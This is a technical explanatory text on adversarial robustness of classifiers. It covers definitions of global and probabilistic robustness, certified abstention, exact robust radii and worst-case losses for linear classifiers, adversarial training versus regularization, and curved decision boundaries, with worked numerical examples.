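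Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this impossibility that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They start from a definition by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is "constant within some set around x". Izza and Marques-Silva formalize this as global robustness with one ε for all inputs, but the quoted definition lets the set vary with the input. For the one-feature rule, the prediction is constant on any interval around x with a radius below |x − 0.6946|, which is 0.3054 at x = 1 and 0.0054 at x = 0.7. The interval shrinks to a single point only at the boundary. A strict reader may not count that as a guarantee, but every other input still has a useful one.

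They also treat it as an error to declare the one-feature rule robust for ε < 0.0054 based on its training points. That claim is true of those five points and becomes false only when someone extends it to all inputs. They also criticize VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, which tests robustness around inputs sampled from existing datasets. They hold that any result there declaring a network robust must be incorrect. Likewise, a correct proof for a sampled image remains correct even though the network has a boundary somewhere else.

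Their case is stronger for inputs that nobody sampled. They argue that restricting the claim to a data distribution cannot give absolute guarantees, because a distribution makes some inputs unlikely without ruling them out. They are right, and this matters to anyone who needs a guarantee for every input that might arrive. They add that inferring a distribution from a tiny part of the input space can introduce errors. But estimating the share of inputs with a certificate requires only random draws from the distribution, not a model of it, and 10,000 independent test inputs are enough to estimate that share to within about one percentage point. The estimate depends on the classifier meeting similar inputs in use. If inputs to the one-feature rule are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% lie within 0.005 of its boundary, but if they cluster tightly around 0.6946, nearly all do.

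### Letting the classifier give no answer

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes global robustness achievable by adding an output ⊥, which means "no answer". A classifier F with this output is globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, F gives both the same answer or returns ⊥ on at least one. A strip of ⊥ outputs at least ε wide must therefore separate regions with different answers.

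One can build such a classifier from any classifier h by answering only where h is locally robust at radius ε/2. Suppose the new classifier answers on two inputs within ε of each other. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so h gives the midpoint the same answer as both inputs, and the two answers must agree. For the one-feature rule and ε = 0.1, the new classifier gives no answer between 0.6446 and 0.7446. Of the five training points, only 0.7 falls in that interval.

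For neural networks, Leino and colleagues decide when to refuse with the help of Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a score is the greatest rate at which it can change per unit of change in the input. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, Kᵢ an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and j the class with the highest score. A change of size at most ε lowers yⱼ by at most Kⱼε and raises any other yᵢ by at most Kᵢε. The network gets an extra output for ⊥ with the score

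y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε].

If yⱼ is higher than y_⊥, no other class can score higher than class j within the ball, so the prediction is certified. Using ε/2 in this formula makes the network globally robust at ε.

A classifier that always returns ⊥ also satisfies the definition, so global robustness is informative only together with the share of inputs that get a correct answer. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, Leino and colleagues' network gave correct and certified answers for 63% of test images, more than any earlier method they compared. A change of that size could turn two pixels fully from black to white and a third part of the way. The definition also allows an attacker to turn an answer into a refusal by pushing an input into the strip where the classifier returns ⊥. The harm depends on what happens to refused inputs.

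The guarantee also depends on the software computing values of Kᵢ that are true upper bounds. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certifiers could issue false certificates in some circumstances, and that an attacker could exploit this. Many of these certifiers estimate the bounds by power iteration, as Leino and colleagues did. This method is approximate and does not guarantee an upper bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the program meets its specification.

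### Requiring robustness only of confident answers

A definition can also exempt inputs near the boundary by requiring robustness only where the classifier is confident. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) measure confidence as the chosen class's score minus the next highest score. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if no allowed change alters its answer on any input it assigns to that class with confidence of at least δ. They then look for the smallest such δ. The one-feature rule's score changes by 0.932 per unit of input, so if its confidence is the absolute value of that score, robustness to changes of up to 0.1 requires a δ of just over 0.093.

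The property can be defined for any kind of change. For example, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen computed the smallest confidence δ in a "2" at which blackening a 3 × 3 square at the centre of the image can never change a digit classifier's answer to "3". The result covers every possible grid of pixels, including meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal description of which grids are images. The smallest δ may therefore be higher than it would need to be for real images alone.

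Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call this kind of requirement asymmetric because it depends on the classifier's confidence about only the original input. Their symmetric version forbids different answers for two nearby inputs only if the classifier is confident about both. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and a small change makes it classify the picture as a cat with 60% confidence. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric requirement but not the symmetric one.

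At the same threshold, the asymmetric version implies the symmetric one, but the converse is false. One counterexample is a classifier with one feature x and class scores x and 0. Its confidence, expressed as a probability, is at least 75% when |x| ≥ ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Confident inputs of different classes are therefore at least 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2 apart, so the symmetric version holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric version fails because a change of 1.5 takes the confident input 1.1 to −0.4, which the classifier assigns to the other class.

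The symmetric version suits a system that rejects answers below the threshold or passes them to a person. If the classifier returns ⊥ in those cases, it satisfies Leino and colleagues' definition. If the system acts on every answer, the asymmetric version is more suitable, since an attacker gains from a wrong answer whatever the classifier's confidence.

A confidence threshold can also be so high that no input reaches it. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports the lowest thresholds at which networks trained on the Adult dataset are globally robust. For the larger changes tested, no valid input could reach the reported threshold in any of the five trained networks. The property then holds only because it applies to no input, much as a classifier that always returns ⊥ is globally robust.

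### Limiting the change in the scores

Another approach limits how far the scores may move, whether or not the predicted class changes. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of global robustness with two parameters, ε for the inputs and δ for the outputs. In the usual form, any two inputs within ε of each other must have scores that differ by at most δ. The one-feature rule satisfies this everywhere for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0932, even across its decision boundary, because a score can change sign while moving by at most δ.

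Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four properties of this general kind, each defined on the ball of radius ε around an input x:

- classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score at every x' in the ball;
- strong classification robustness: the probability that the network gives the correct class stays above a threshold η throughout the ball;
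- standard robustness: ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x' in the ball;
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x' − x‖ for every x' in the ball.

Casadio and colleagues use "standard robustness" to mean a limit on the scores. The usual definition of adversarial robustness corresponds to what they call "classification robustness".

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability. Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because ‖x' − x‖ is at most ε. The converse is false because standard robustness allows the scores to change by up to δ however close x' is to x, while the Lipschitz limit shrinks as x' approaches x.

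Neither of the two score properties implies either of the two classification properties, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an image to which a network assigns a 51% probability of being a 7. A small change to the image that lowers this to 49% can flip the answer to 9, although the scores have hardly moved. If the change instead raises it to 91%, the scores move a great deal but the answer stays the same. The properties mostly agree on confident answers, because the gap between two scores moves by at most 2δ if no score moves by more than δ. An answer that leads by more than 2δ therefore cannot change.

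Casadio and colleagues then tested how often small networks have these properties. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and trained four networks on each. Every network had a hidden layer of 30 neurons. A verification program called Marabou checked 200 test images per collection, with ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, δ = 10 and L = 10. The shares of images with each property were:

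| Images | Training aimed at | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Clothing | strong classification robustness | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Clothing | standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Clothing | Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | accuracy only | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | strong classification robustness | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
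| Traffic signs | standard robustness | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Lipschitz robustness | 4.5% | 97.0% | 0% |

No network had the Lipschitz property on any image, not even the two trained for it. Those two still had standard robustness on 100% and 97% of images. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a network satisfy a weaker one.

The contrast between 0% and 97–100% comes partly from the settings and partly from the logic of the definitions. At the edge of the ball, Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 allows the scores to move by 10 × 0.1 = 1, while standard robustness allows them to move by 10. The Lipschitz limit was therefore at least ten times tighter everywhere in the ball. Networks of this type always satisfy the Lipschitz property for a large enough L, so the 0% results apply to L = 10, not to Lipschitz robustness in general.

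The classification column matters most to a user who acts on the network's answer. The best traffic-sign network had standard robustness on 97% of images but gave the correct answer throughout the ball on only 4.5%. Casadio and colleagues nevertheless advise against using the two classification properties where possible, because their requirements contradict each other when a real class boundary crosses the ball. Limiting how much the scores can change avoids the contradiction, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same only when the limit, δ, is small compared with the top score's lead over the next.

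### Random changes: probabilistic robustness

The properties so far all fail if a single point in the ball violates them. Probabilistic robustness measures how often a random change does harm. For an input x with label y, it is

PR(x, ε) = P[h(x + δ) = y],

where δ is now a random change, for example one drawn evenly from the ball of radius ε. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the approach to work by Webb and co-authors from 2018. Supporters argue that many applications need only keep the risk of failure below some acceptable level.

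This does not make the classifier robust at every input. At the boundary of the one-feature rule, half of all uniformly random changes lead to each answer, so the value is 50% for every ε. At the training point 0.7, the value is about 53% when ε = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. They report the average of PR over the test images that a network classifies correctly, and also the share of those images for which PR reaches a chosen level such as 99%. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include the following, where random changes are drawn evenly and the radius limits the change in each colour value:

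| Training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average PR, radius 0.03 | Average PR, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network withstands almost 98% of small random changes but no adversarial attacks. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar pattern with noise on MNIST digits. Robustness to attacks is a better guide to robustness to random changes than the reverse, as adversarial training gave better average results than training on random noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that separate training methods for random changes may have little practical use.

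That conclusion depends on leaving out the images that a network misclassifies before any change is made. Zhang and colleagues leave them out because a network that keeps repeating a mistake is not usefully robust. If each such image counted as a failure instead, as it does in the robust error, the ordinary network would score about 94.85% × 97.64% ≈ 92.6% at radius 0.03 and the adversarially trained one about 83.5%, which reverses their order. The adversarially trained network makes more mistakes on unchanged images, and for random changes this small, those mistakes outweigh the benefit of its larger margins. At radius 0.12 it is ahead again, with about 80% against 45%.

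The result also depends on the kind of noise. At the 0.12 setting, the ordinary network's average falls from 47% with uniform noise to about 31% with Gaussian noise. *Get Global Guarantees* criticizes another choice, the share of harmful changes an input may have and still count as robust. This tolerance needs its own justification, and a finite sample can confirm that an input meets it only with some chance of error, which adds another parameter. The paper instead proposes "tower robustness", a measure based on hypothesis testing. It is named after the tower law of probability, by which averaging the failure probabilities of individual inputs gives the failure probability for a random input under a random change.

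## How is the robustness of a linear classifier calculated?

For a linear classifier, the robust radius at any input is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The same dual norm gives the exact worst-case loss and determines which linear classifier is most robust on a given training set.

### The distance to the boundary

Let f(x) = w·x + b be the classifier's score for an input x. If an attacker adds δ to x, the score changes by w·δ. The dual norm ‖w‖*, which is used to calculate the robust radius, is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size at most 1.

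1. Every change satisfies |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖*‖δ‖, because dividing δ by its own size gives a change of size 1, and reversing a change does not alter its size.
2. To reach the decision boundary, a change must cancel the score, so w·δ = −f(x). Its size is therefore at least |f(x)|/‖w‖*.
3. Some change is exactly that small. If u is a change of size 1 with w·u = ‖w‖*, then δ = −(f(x)/‖w‖*)u cancels the score and has size |f(x)|/‖w‖*.

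Hence

ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

The direction u depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, every coordinate may move by 1, so u moves each one according to the sign of its weight, and ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. Under ℓ1, the coordinates share a total movement of 1, which has the most effect on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and ‖w‖* is that absolute weight. Under ℓ2, u points along w, and ‖w‖* is the ordinary length of w. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the smallest change has the coordinates

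δᵢ = −f(x) · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1) / (Σⱼ|wⱼ|^q).

With p = 2 this becomes −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², the form in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

For w = (3, −4), b = 10 and x = (1, 2), the score is 3 − 8 + 10 = 5, so the classifier outputs +1.

| Norm | Dual norm of w | Robust radius | Smallest change | Input on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5/4 | (0, 1.25) | (1, 3.25) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 2.8) |
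| ℓ∞ | 7 | 5/7 | (−5/7, 5/7) | (2/7, 19/7) |

All three changes lower the score by 5. For example, the ℓ2 change contributes 3 × (−0.6) − 4 × 0.8 = −5. The radii are distances in different norms, so the fact that 5/4 exceeds 5/7 does not mean the classifier is more robust in ℓ1 than in ℓ∞.

The formula assumes that every point of the ball is a legal input. If coordinates must stay within a range, as with pixels, the true radius can be larger. Suppose both coordinates in the example must lie between 0 and 2.5. The ℓ1 change (0, 1.25) is then illegal, because the second coordinate can rise by only 0.5. That lowers the score by 2, and the first coordinate must fall by 1 to lower it by the remaining 3. The smallest legal change is therefore (−1, 0.5), and the ℓ1 radius grows from 1.25 to 1.5. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko,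 2017) gives algorithms for such ranges whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of coordinates.

### More than two classes

With several classes, each class j has its own linear score fⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + bⱼ. Class c stops winning as soon as one other class catches up with it, and the difference f_c − fⱼ is itself a linear score with weights w_c − wⱼ. The robust radius is therefore the smallest of the pairwise distances:

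ρ(x) = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖*.

Hein and Andriushchenko derive this as a special case of a lower bound for differentiable classifiers, which they show is exact for linear classifiers. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack built on linear approximations, explains that the inputs assigned to class c form a region with flat faces, and that the smallest ℓ2 change moves the input straight to the nearest face.

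The nearest face may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Let class A have the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 10 from the example, class B the constant score 0, and class C the score 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 6. At (1, 2), the scores are 5, 0 and 3. Class C's score is 2 below A's, and A's weights minus C's are (0, −1), which has ℓ2 norm 1, so making the two scores equal takes an ℓ2 change of 2/1 = 2. Class B's score is 5 below A's, but A's weights minus B's are (3, −4), which has norm 5, so a change of 5/5 = 1 is enough.

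Taking the norm of each class's weights separately, instead of subtracting the weights first, can underestimate the radius. The formula that Leino and colleagues used to certify neural networks adds a separate Lipschitz constant for each class. Here those constants are 5 for A and √18 ≈ 4.24 for C, so the formula would certify a radius of only 2/9.24 ≈ 0.22, although the true radius is 1. The scores for A and C respond to most changes in nearly the same way, and adding their constants does not account for this. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses pairwise differences for classifiers that first pass the input through a linear map W. The weights of the combined classifier differ by Wᵀ(u_c − uⱼ), where the vectors u are the weights applied after the map.

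### One direction for every input

The direction u depends on the weights and the norm but not on x. For a two-class linear classifier, the worst change of size ε is therefore −εu for every input with the answer +1 and εu for every input with the answer −1. An attacker can calculate u once and reuse it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports an experiment with logistic regression, which trains a linear score and converts it into a probability. The classifier distinguished 3s from 7s in MNIST with an error of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the error to 99%. The pattern of signs does not look like a 3, a 7 or a mixture of the two. Every non-zero weight, however small, adds to the effect of an ℓ∞ attack, which is why the number of pixels matters.

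The calculation is also cheap. One pass through the weights gives ‖w‖*, and after that each input requires only its score. An input x with label y is robust at radius ε if y·f(x) > ε‖w‖*, so

R_ε(f) = P[Y·f(X) ≤ ε‖w‖*],

if inputs exactly on the boundary count as failures. Sorting the test inputs by y·f(x)/‖w‖* yields the whole robustness curve at once. An attack and a certificate also agree exactly here, whereas for most neural networks an attack gives one bound and a certificate another.

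Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the classifications nor the robustness radius. With w = (30, −40) and b = 100, the score at (1, 2) is 50 and the ℓ2 norm of the weights is also 50, so the radius is still 1. A high score is therefore evidence of robustness only after it is divided by the dual norm of the weights. However, properties that limit how far the scores may move, such as Casadio and colleagues' standard robustness, do depend on this scale. Multiplying every score by ten can violate them without changing any classification.

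Rescaling only one feature changes the radius because it changes which perturbations count as small. Suppose the second feature is measured in a unit ten times smaller, so that its value goes from 2 to 20 and its weight from −4 to −0.4. The classifier gives the same answers as before, but its ℓ2 radius rises from 1 to 5/√9.16 ≈ 1.65.

### The worst-case loss

Training minimizes a loss, which is a smoother measure of failure than a count of errors. Most losses for two-class classification depend only on the margin m = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is correct, and they fall or stay level as m grows. The lowest margin in the ball is m − ε‖w‖*, so for any such loss L

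max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(y·f(x + δ)) = L(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖*).

Logistic regression uses the loss L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. In the example, the margin is 5 and the loss is 0.007. ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.5 × 5, to 2.5, which raises the loss to 0.079. ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.5 × 7, to 1.5, which raises the loss to 0.201.

A similar formula covers regression, where a linear rule predicts a number instead of a class. The worst case adds ε‖w‖* to the absolute prediction error. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the worst case for any convex loss can be found by comparing the loss at two scores, f(x) + ε‖w‖* and f(x) − ε‖w‖*.

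Adversarial training normally alternates between searching for the worst change to each input and adjusting the weights. For a two-class linear classifier, the worst change has a closed form, so no search is needed. If the loss is also convex, as the logistic loss is, the remaining problem is convex and every local minimum is a global one. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses the closed form to analyze how stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each random example, behaves when there are very many features.

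The closed form only partly holds for more than two classes. The robust radius is still exact, but the usual loss depends on all the score differences together, and one change to the input usually cannot be the worst for every difference. Subtracting the full penalty from each difference therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Non-linear classifiers generally have no such formula. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) trains kernel machines, whose scores are usually weighted sums of similarities to the training examples, by minimizing an upper bound on their worst-case loss.

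### The most robust linear classifier

Training data are linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. Among such classifiers, the most robust one has the largest value of

min over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖*,

which is the smallest robust radius of any training example. This is exactly what a maximum-margin classifier maximizes. Since rescaling w and b changes nothing, one can set the smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) to 1. The smallest radius is then 1/‖w‖*, and maximizing it means finding the weights with the smallest dual norm that still give every example a margin of at least 1. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, take this equivalence from earlier work on robust optimization by Ben-Tal and co-authors. With the ℓ2 norm, the result is the classical support vector machine for separable data.

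Each norm can have a different winner. Suppose the training data are (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. With b = 0, both points have the same radius:

| Weights | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | **3** | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | **2.24** | 1.67 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The values in bold are the largest possible for each norm. The classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores the second feature, which helps under ℓ∞ because an attacker can move both features by the full amount at once.

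Ordinary training can find these classifiers without any adversarial examples. Faghri and colleagues show this by combining the equivalence with a theorem about the direction the weights settle in when the data are separable, the loss is e^(−m) and the constant b is left out. Gradient descent tends to the classifier that is most robust in ℓ2. Coordinate descent, which adjusts only the weight with the steepest slope, tends to the one for ℓ∞. Sign gradient descent, which moves all weights by equal amounts, tends to the one for ℓ1. In the two-point example, the direction of steepest descent from zero weights is (2, 1), so on the first step the three methods already move towards (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively.

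The choice of optimizer therefore affects which attacks a linear classifier withstands, even if nobody had robustness in mind. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that for Adam, a widely used optimizer for neural networks, the resulting classifier can also depend on how many examples each step uses. When each step uses the whole training set, Adam tends to the ℓ∞-max-margin classifier. The ℓ∞ norm here measures the weights, so this classifier is the most robust against ℓ1 changes to the input. On one family of datasets, Adam with one example per step tends to the ℓ2-max-margin classifier instead.

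Adversarial training at a fixed radius does not necessarily find the most robust classifier, as Faghri and colleagues point out. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, identify what it finds for logistic regression with ℓ∞ changes of up to ε. If the data remain separable after such changes, gradient descent tends to the direction that maximizes

min over i of (yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

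One can picture each training point as a small ℓ∞ box of possible inputs. Training converges to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 distance to the nearest box. For the two-point data, its weights point in the direction (2 − ε, 1 − ε) when ε is below 1. At ε = 0.5, that direction is (3, 1) and the ℓ∞ radius is 1.75, which is more than the 0.5 used in training but less than the maximum of 2. Training converges to the direction (1, 0) only when ε is at least 1. If ε exceeds the largest achievable radius, no linear classifier can be robust on every example, and if ε is large enough, the optimal classifier gives every input the same label.

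An earlier proof of this limit required step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of features grows. Feng and Paudice prove it for any constant step size, which is what people use in practice. They also show that the distance between the current direction and the limit shrinks at the rate (ln ln t)/(ln t), where t is the number of steps, and that no faster rate holds in general. This expression falls only from about 0.19 after a million steps to about 0.12 after a trillion.

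In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a well-chosen large step size speeds up training, and the loss eventually falls at every step, though it may fluctuate at first. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training, large steps may not speed up training, and the loss may never start to fall steadily. For any number of steps T above a modest minimum, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often. This happens because the term ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Gradient descent keeps overshooting the kink, so weights that should be zero oscillate around it, and each of them adds to the penalty.

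Their dataset is a single example with one useful feature and 16T⁴ nearly useless ones, or 1.6 billion when T = 100. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every dataset, but we can conclude little from it about typical ones. For any one dataset, the loss still falls roughly in proportion to 1/t in the long run.

Other algorithms avoid the kink. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty in the loss with a new variable that must be at least as large as the penalty. This makes the loss smooth. At the end of each step, the algorithm moves the weights and the new variable to the nearest values that satisfy this requirement.

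### Adversarial training and regularization

The penalty ε‖w‖* resembles regularization, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss to keep the model from fitting noise in its data. Ridge regression penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, while lasso penalizes their ℓ1 norm, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Since ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞, one would expect ℓ∞ adversarial training to behave like lasso and ℓ2 adversarial training to behave like ridge.

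In classification, an exact match exists, but for a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and an adversary with one budget C for the whole training set, so that the sizes of all the changes together may not exceed C. If the data are not separable, the worst total loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + C‖w‖*,

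which is the objective of a support vector machine with a norm penalty. The reason is simple. Some example is always misclassified, and there the hinge loss rises by one for each unit that the margin falls. Spending the whole budget on that example adds C‖w‖*, and no other way of dividing the budget adds more. For separable data the formula is only an upper bound.

In standard adversarial training, every example has its own budget. Suppose three examples have margins −1, 0.5 and 3, and ‖w‖* = 1. Their hinge losses are 2, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 2.5. A shared budget of 0.6 raises the sum to 3.1, while a separate budget of 0.6 for each example raises it to 2.6 + 1.1 + 0 = 3.7. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as overly conservative because they allow the worst disturbance to affect many examples at once. This objection is fair if the changes represent noise in the training data, but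 weaker if they come from an attacker at test time, who can alter every input.

In the third example, the margin is so large that the attack doesn't increase the loss, whereas a penalty outside the loss would still apply. With the logistic loss, the effect of ε‖w‖* shrinks gradually as the margin grows. A small increase in ε‖w‖* raises an example's loss by 0.7% of that increase if its worst-case margin is 5, and by 99.3% if its worst-case margin is −5. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls the ℓ1 penalty "more 'worst case'" than adversarial training because the penalty still applies when every margin is large.

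*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) accepts the algebra but disputes the preference for adversarial training. It argues that adversarial training artificially increases the margin between classes at the risk of overfitting, while a penalty on the weights pushes towards underfitting. It also notes that the earlier paper did not report testing such a penalty on its own logistic regression model. The fading is appropriate if the aim is to resist changes of up to a stated ε, because an example with a large enough margin is already safe from them. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also improves predictions on ordinary inputs.

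In regression, the penalty cannot fade in this way, because errors in either direction count. The adversarial loss for an example with output y is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)². Ribeiro and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives the same solution as lasso under ℓ∞ changes, and as ridge under ℓ2 changes, for some strength of the penalty. This holds if the outputs are positive, the features average zero and the weights are small enough. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost indistinguishable solutions as the penalty and the radius varied.

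The methods part at both extremes, as a single training example shows. Let y = 1, let x have ℓ2 length 1, and write the weights as w = αx. Ridge regression with penalty strength λ minimizes (1 − α)² + λα², so α = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly and never reaches zero. ℓ2 adversarial training minimizes |1 − α| + ε|α|. For every ε below 1 the solution is α = 1, an exact fit, and for every ε above 1 it is α = 0. Ribeiro and colleagues show that both effects are general:

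- With more features than examples, and no redundant examples, adversarial training fits the data exactly for every radius up to a positive threshold. Among all exact fits, it chooses the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm. Ridge and lasso approach such a fit only as their penalty goes to zero.
- Above a second threshold, all the weights are zero. In the diabetes data, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, saw the weights under ℓ2 adversarial training collapse to zero at a radius of about 0.3, while the ridge weights decayed slowly.

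A third, practical difference is that the theoretically recommended penalty for lasso is proportional to the noise in the outputs, which is usually unknown, while the corresponding radius for ℓ∞ adversarial training does not depend on the noise. The 2025 paper on optimization algorithms tested such a default radius on the genomes of 504 wheat lines. Its solver finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day. The predictions explained 35% of the variance in a plant trait, compared with 38% for lasso with a penalty chosen by repeated testing on held-out data. This gap is well within the uncertainty of both figures.

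*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) also connects the regression methods through how the adversary divides its budget. It gives example i its own radius tᵢ and requires that the average of tᵢᵖ not exceed εᵖ. As p goes to infinity, every example gets the full radius ε, as in adversarial training. With ℓ∞ changes and p = 2, the method is the square-root lasso, a variant of lasso that also needs no estimate of the noise. Xu and colleagues' shared total corresponds to p = 1, which works for the hinge loss but makes the worst-case squared loss infinite in this framework.

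Stefansson and colleagues prove that no method in the family from p = 2 to infinity requires knowing the noise level, and that prediction error on the training inputs shrinks at the same rate for every p. With n examples, the rate is 1/√n in general, and 1/n if few features matter and the features are not too strongly correlated. Simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and infinity matched these rates. However, the square-root lasso fits the data exactly up to a radius at least as large as that for adversarial training, and usually larger.

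## What changes when the decision boundary is curved or bent?

When the boundary is not flat, the robust radius is still the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. But the formula |f(x)|/‖w‖* no longer applies, because a non-linear score has no single weight vector. For a simple curve, geometry gives the distance. For a neural network, an exact calculation can take exponentially long, so researchers usually look for upper and lower bounds on the radius.

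### A circular boundary

The classifier with score f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 outputs −1 inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and +1 outside it. The ℓ2 distance from an input x to the boundary is |‖x‖₂ − 1|.

The obvious replacement for the weights is the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate at x. A linear score has the gradient w everywhere. Here the gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂), so it varies from input to input. Putting it into the linear formula gives the estimate |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂:

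| Input | Score | Length of gradient | Linear estimate | True ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

The estimate is the same at (0.5, 0) and (2, 0), although (2, 0) is twice as far from the boundary. Moving from (0.5, 0) to the circle, the score rises increasingly fast, so it reaches zero sooner than its initial slope suggests. Moving in from (2, 0), the slope flattens, so the score takes longer to fall to zero. At the centre the gradient is zero, so the formula fails. The estimate works well close to the boundary, with an error of less than 6% for any input within 0.1 of the circle.

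The direction of the error is predictable here because the score is convex, so it never falls below any of its tangents. The estimate therefore can't be too large where the score is positive or too small where it is negative. Neural network scores are generally not convex, so the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

The estimate also depends on how one writes the score. Multiplying a linear rule's score by a constant left the calculated radius unchanged, but other ways of rewriting a score can change the estimate even when every answer stays the same. For example, the score √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1 gives the same answers as f, but its absolute value is the exact distance to the boundary at every input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes attempts to build neural networks with this property, called signed distance classifiers.

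### Why the choice of norm matters more

For a linear rule, the ratio of the ℓ∞ distance to the ℓ2 distance is ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ at every input, which is 5/7 for weights (3, −4). For the circle, the ratio varies with the input.

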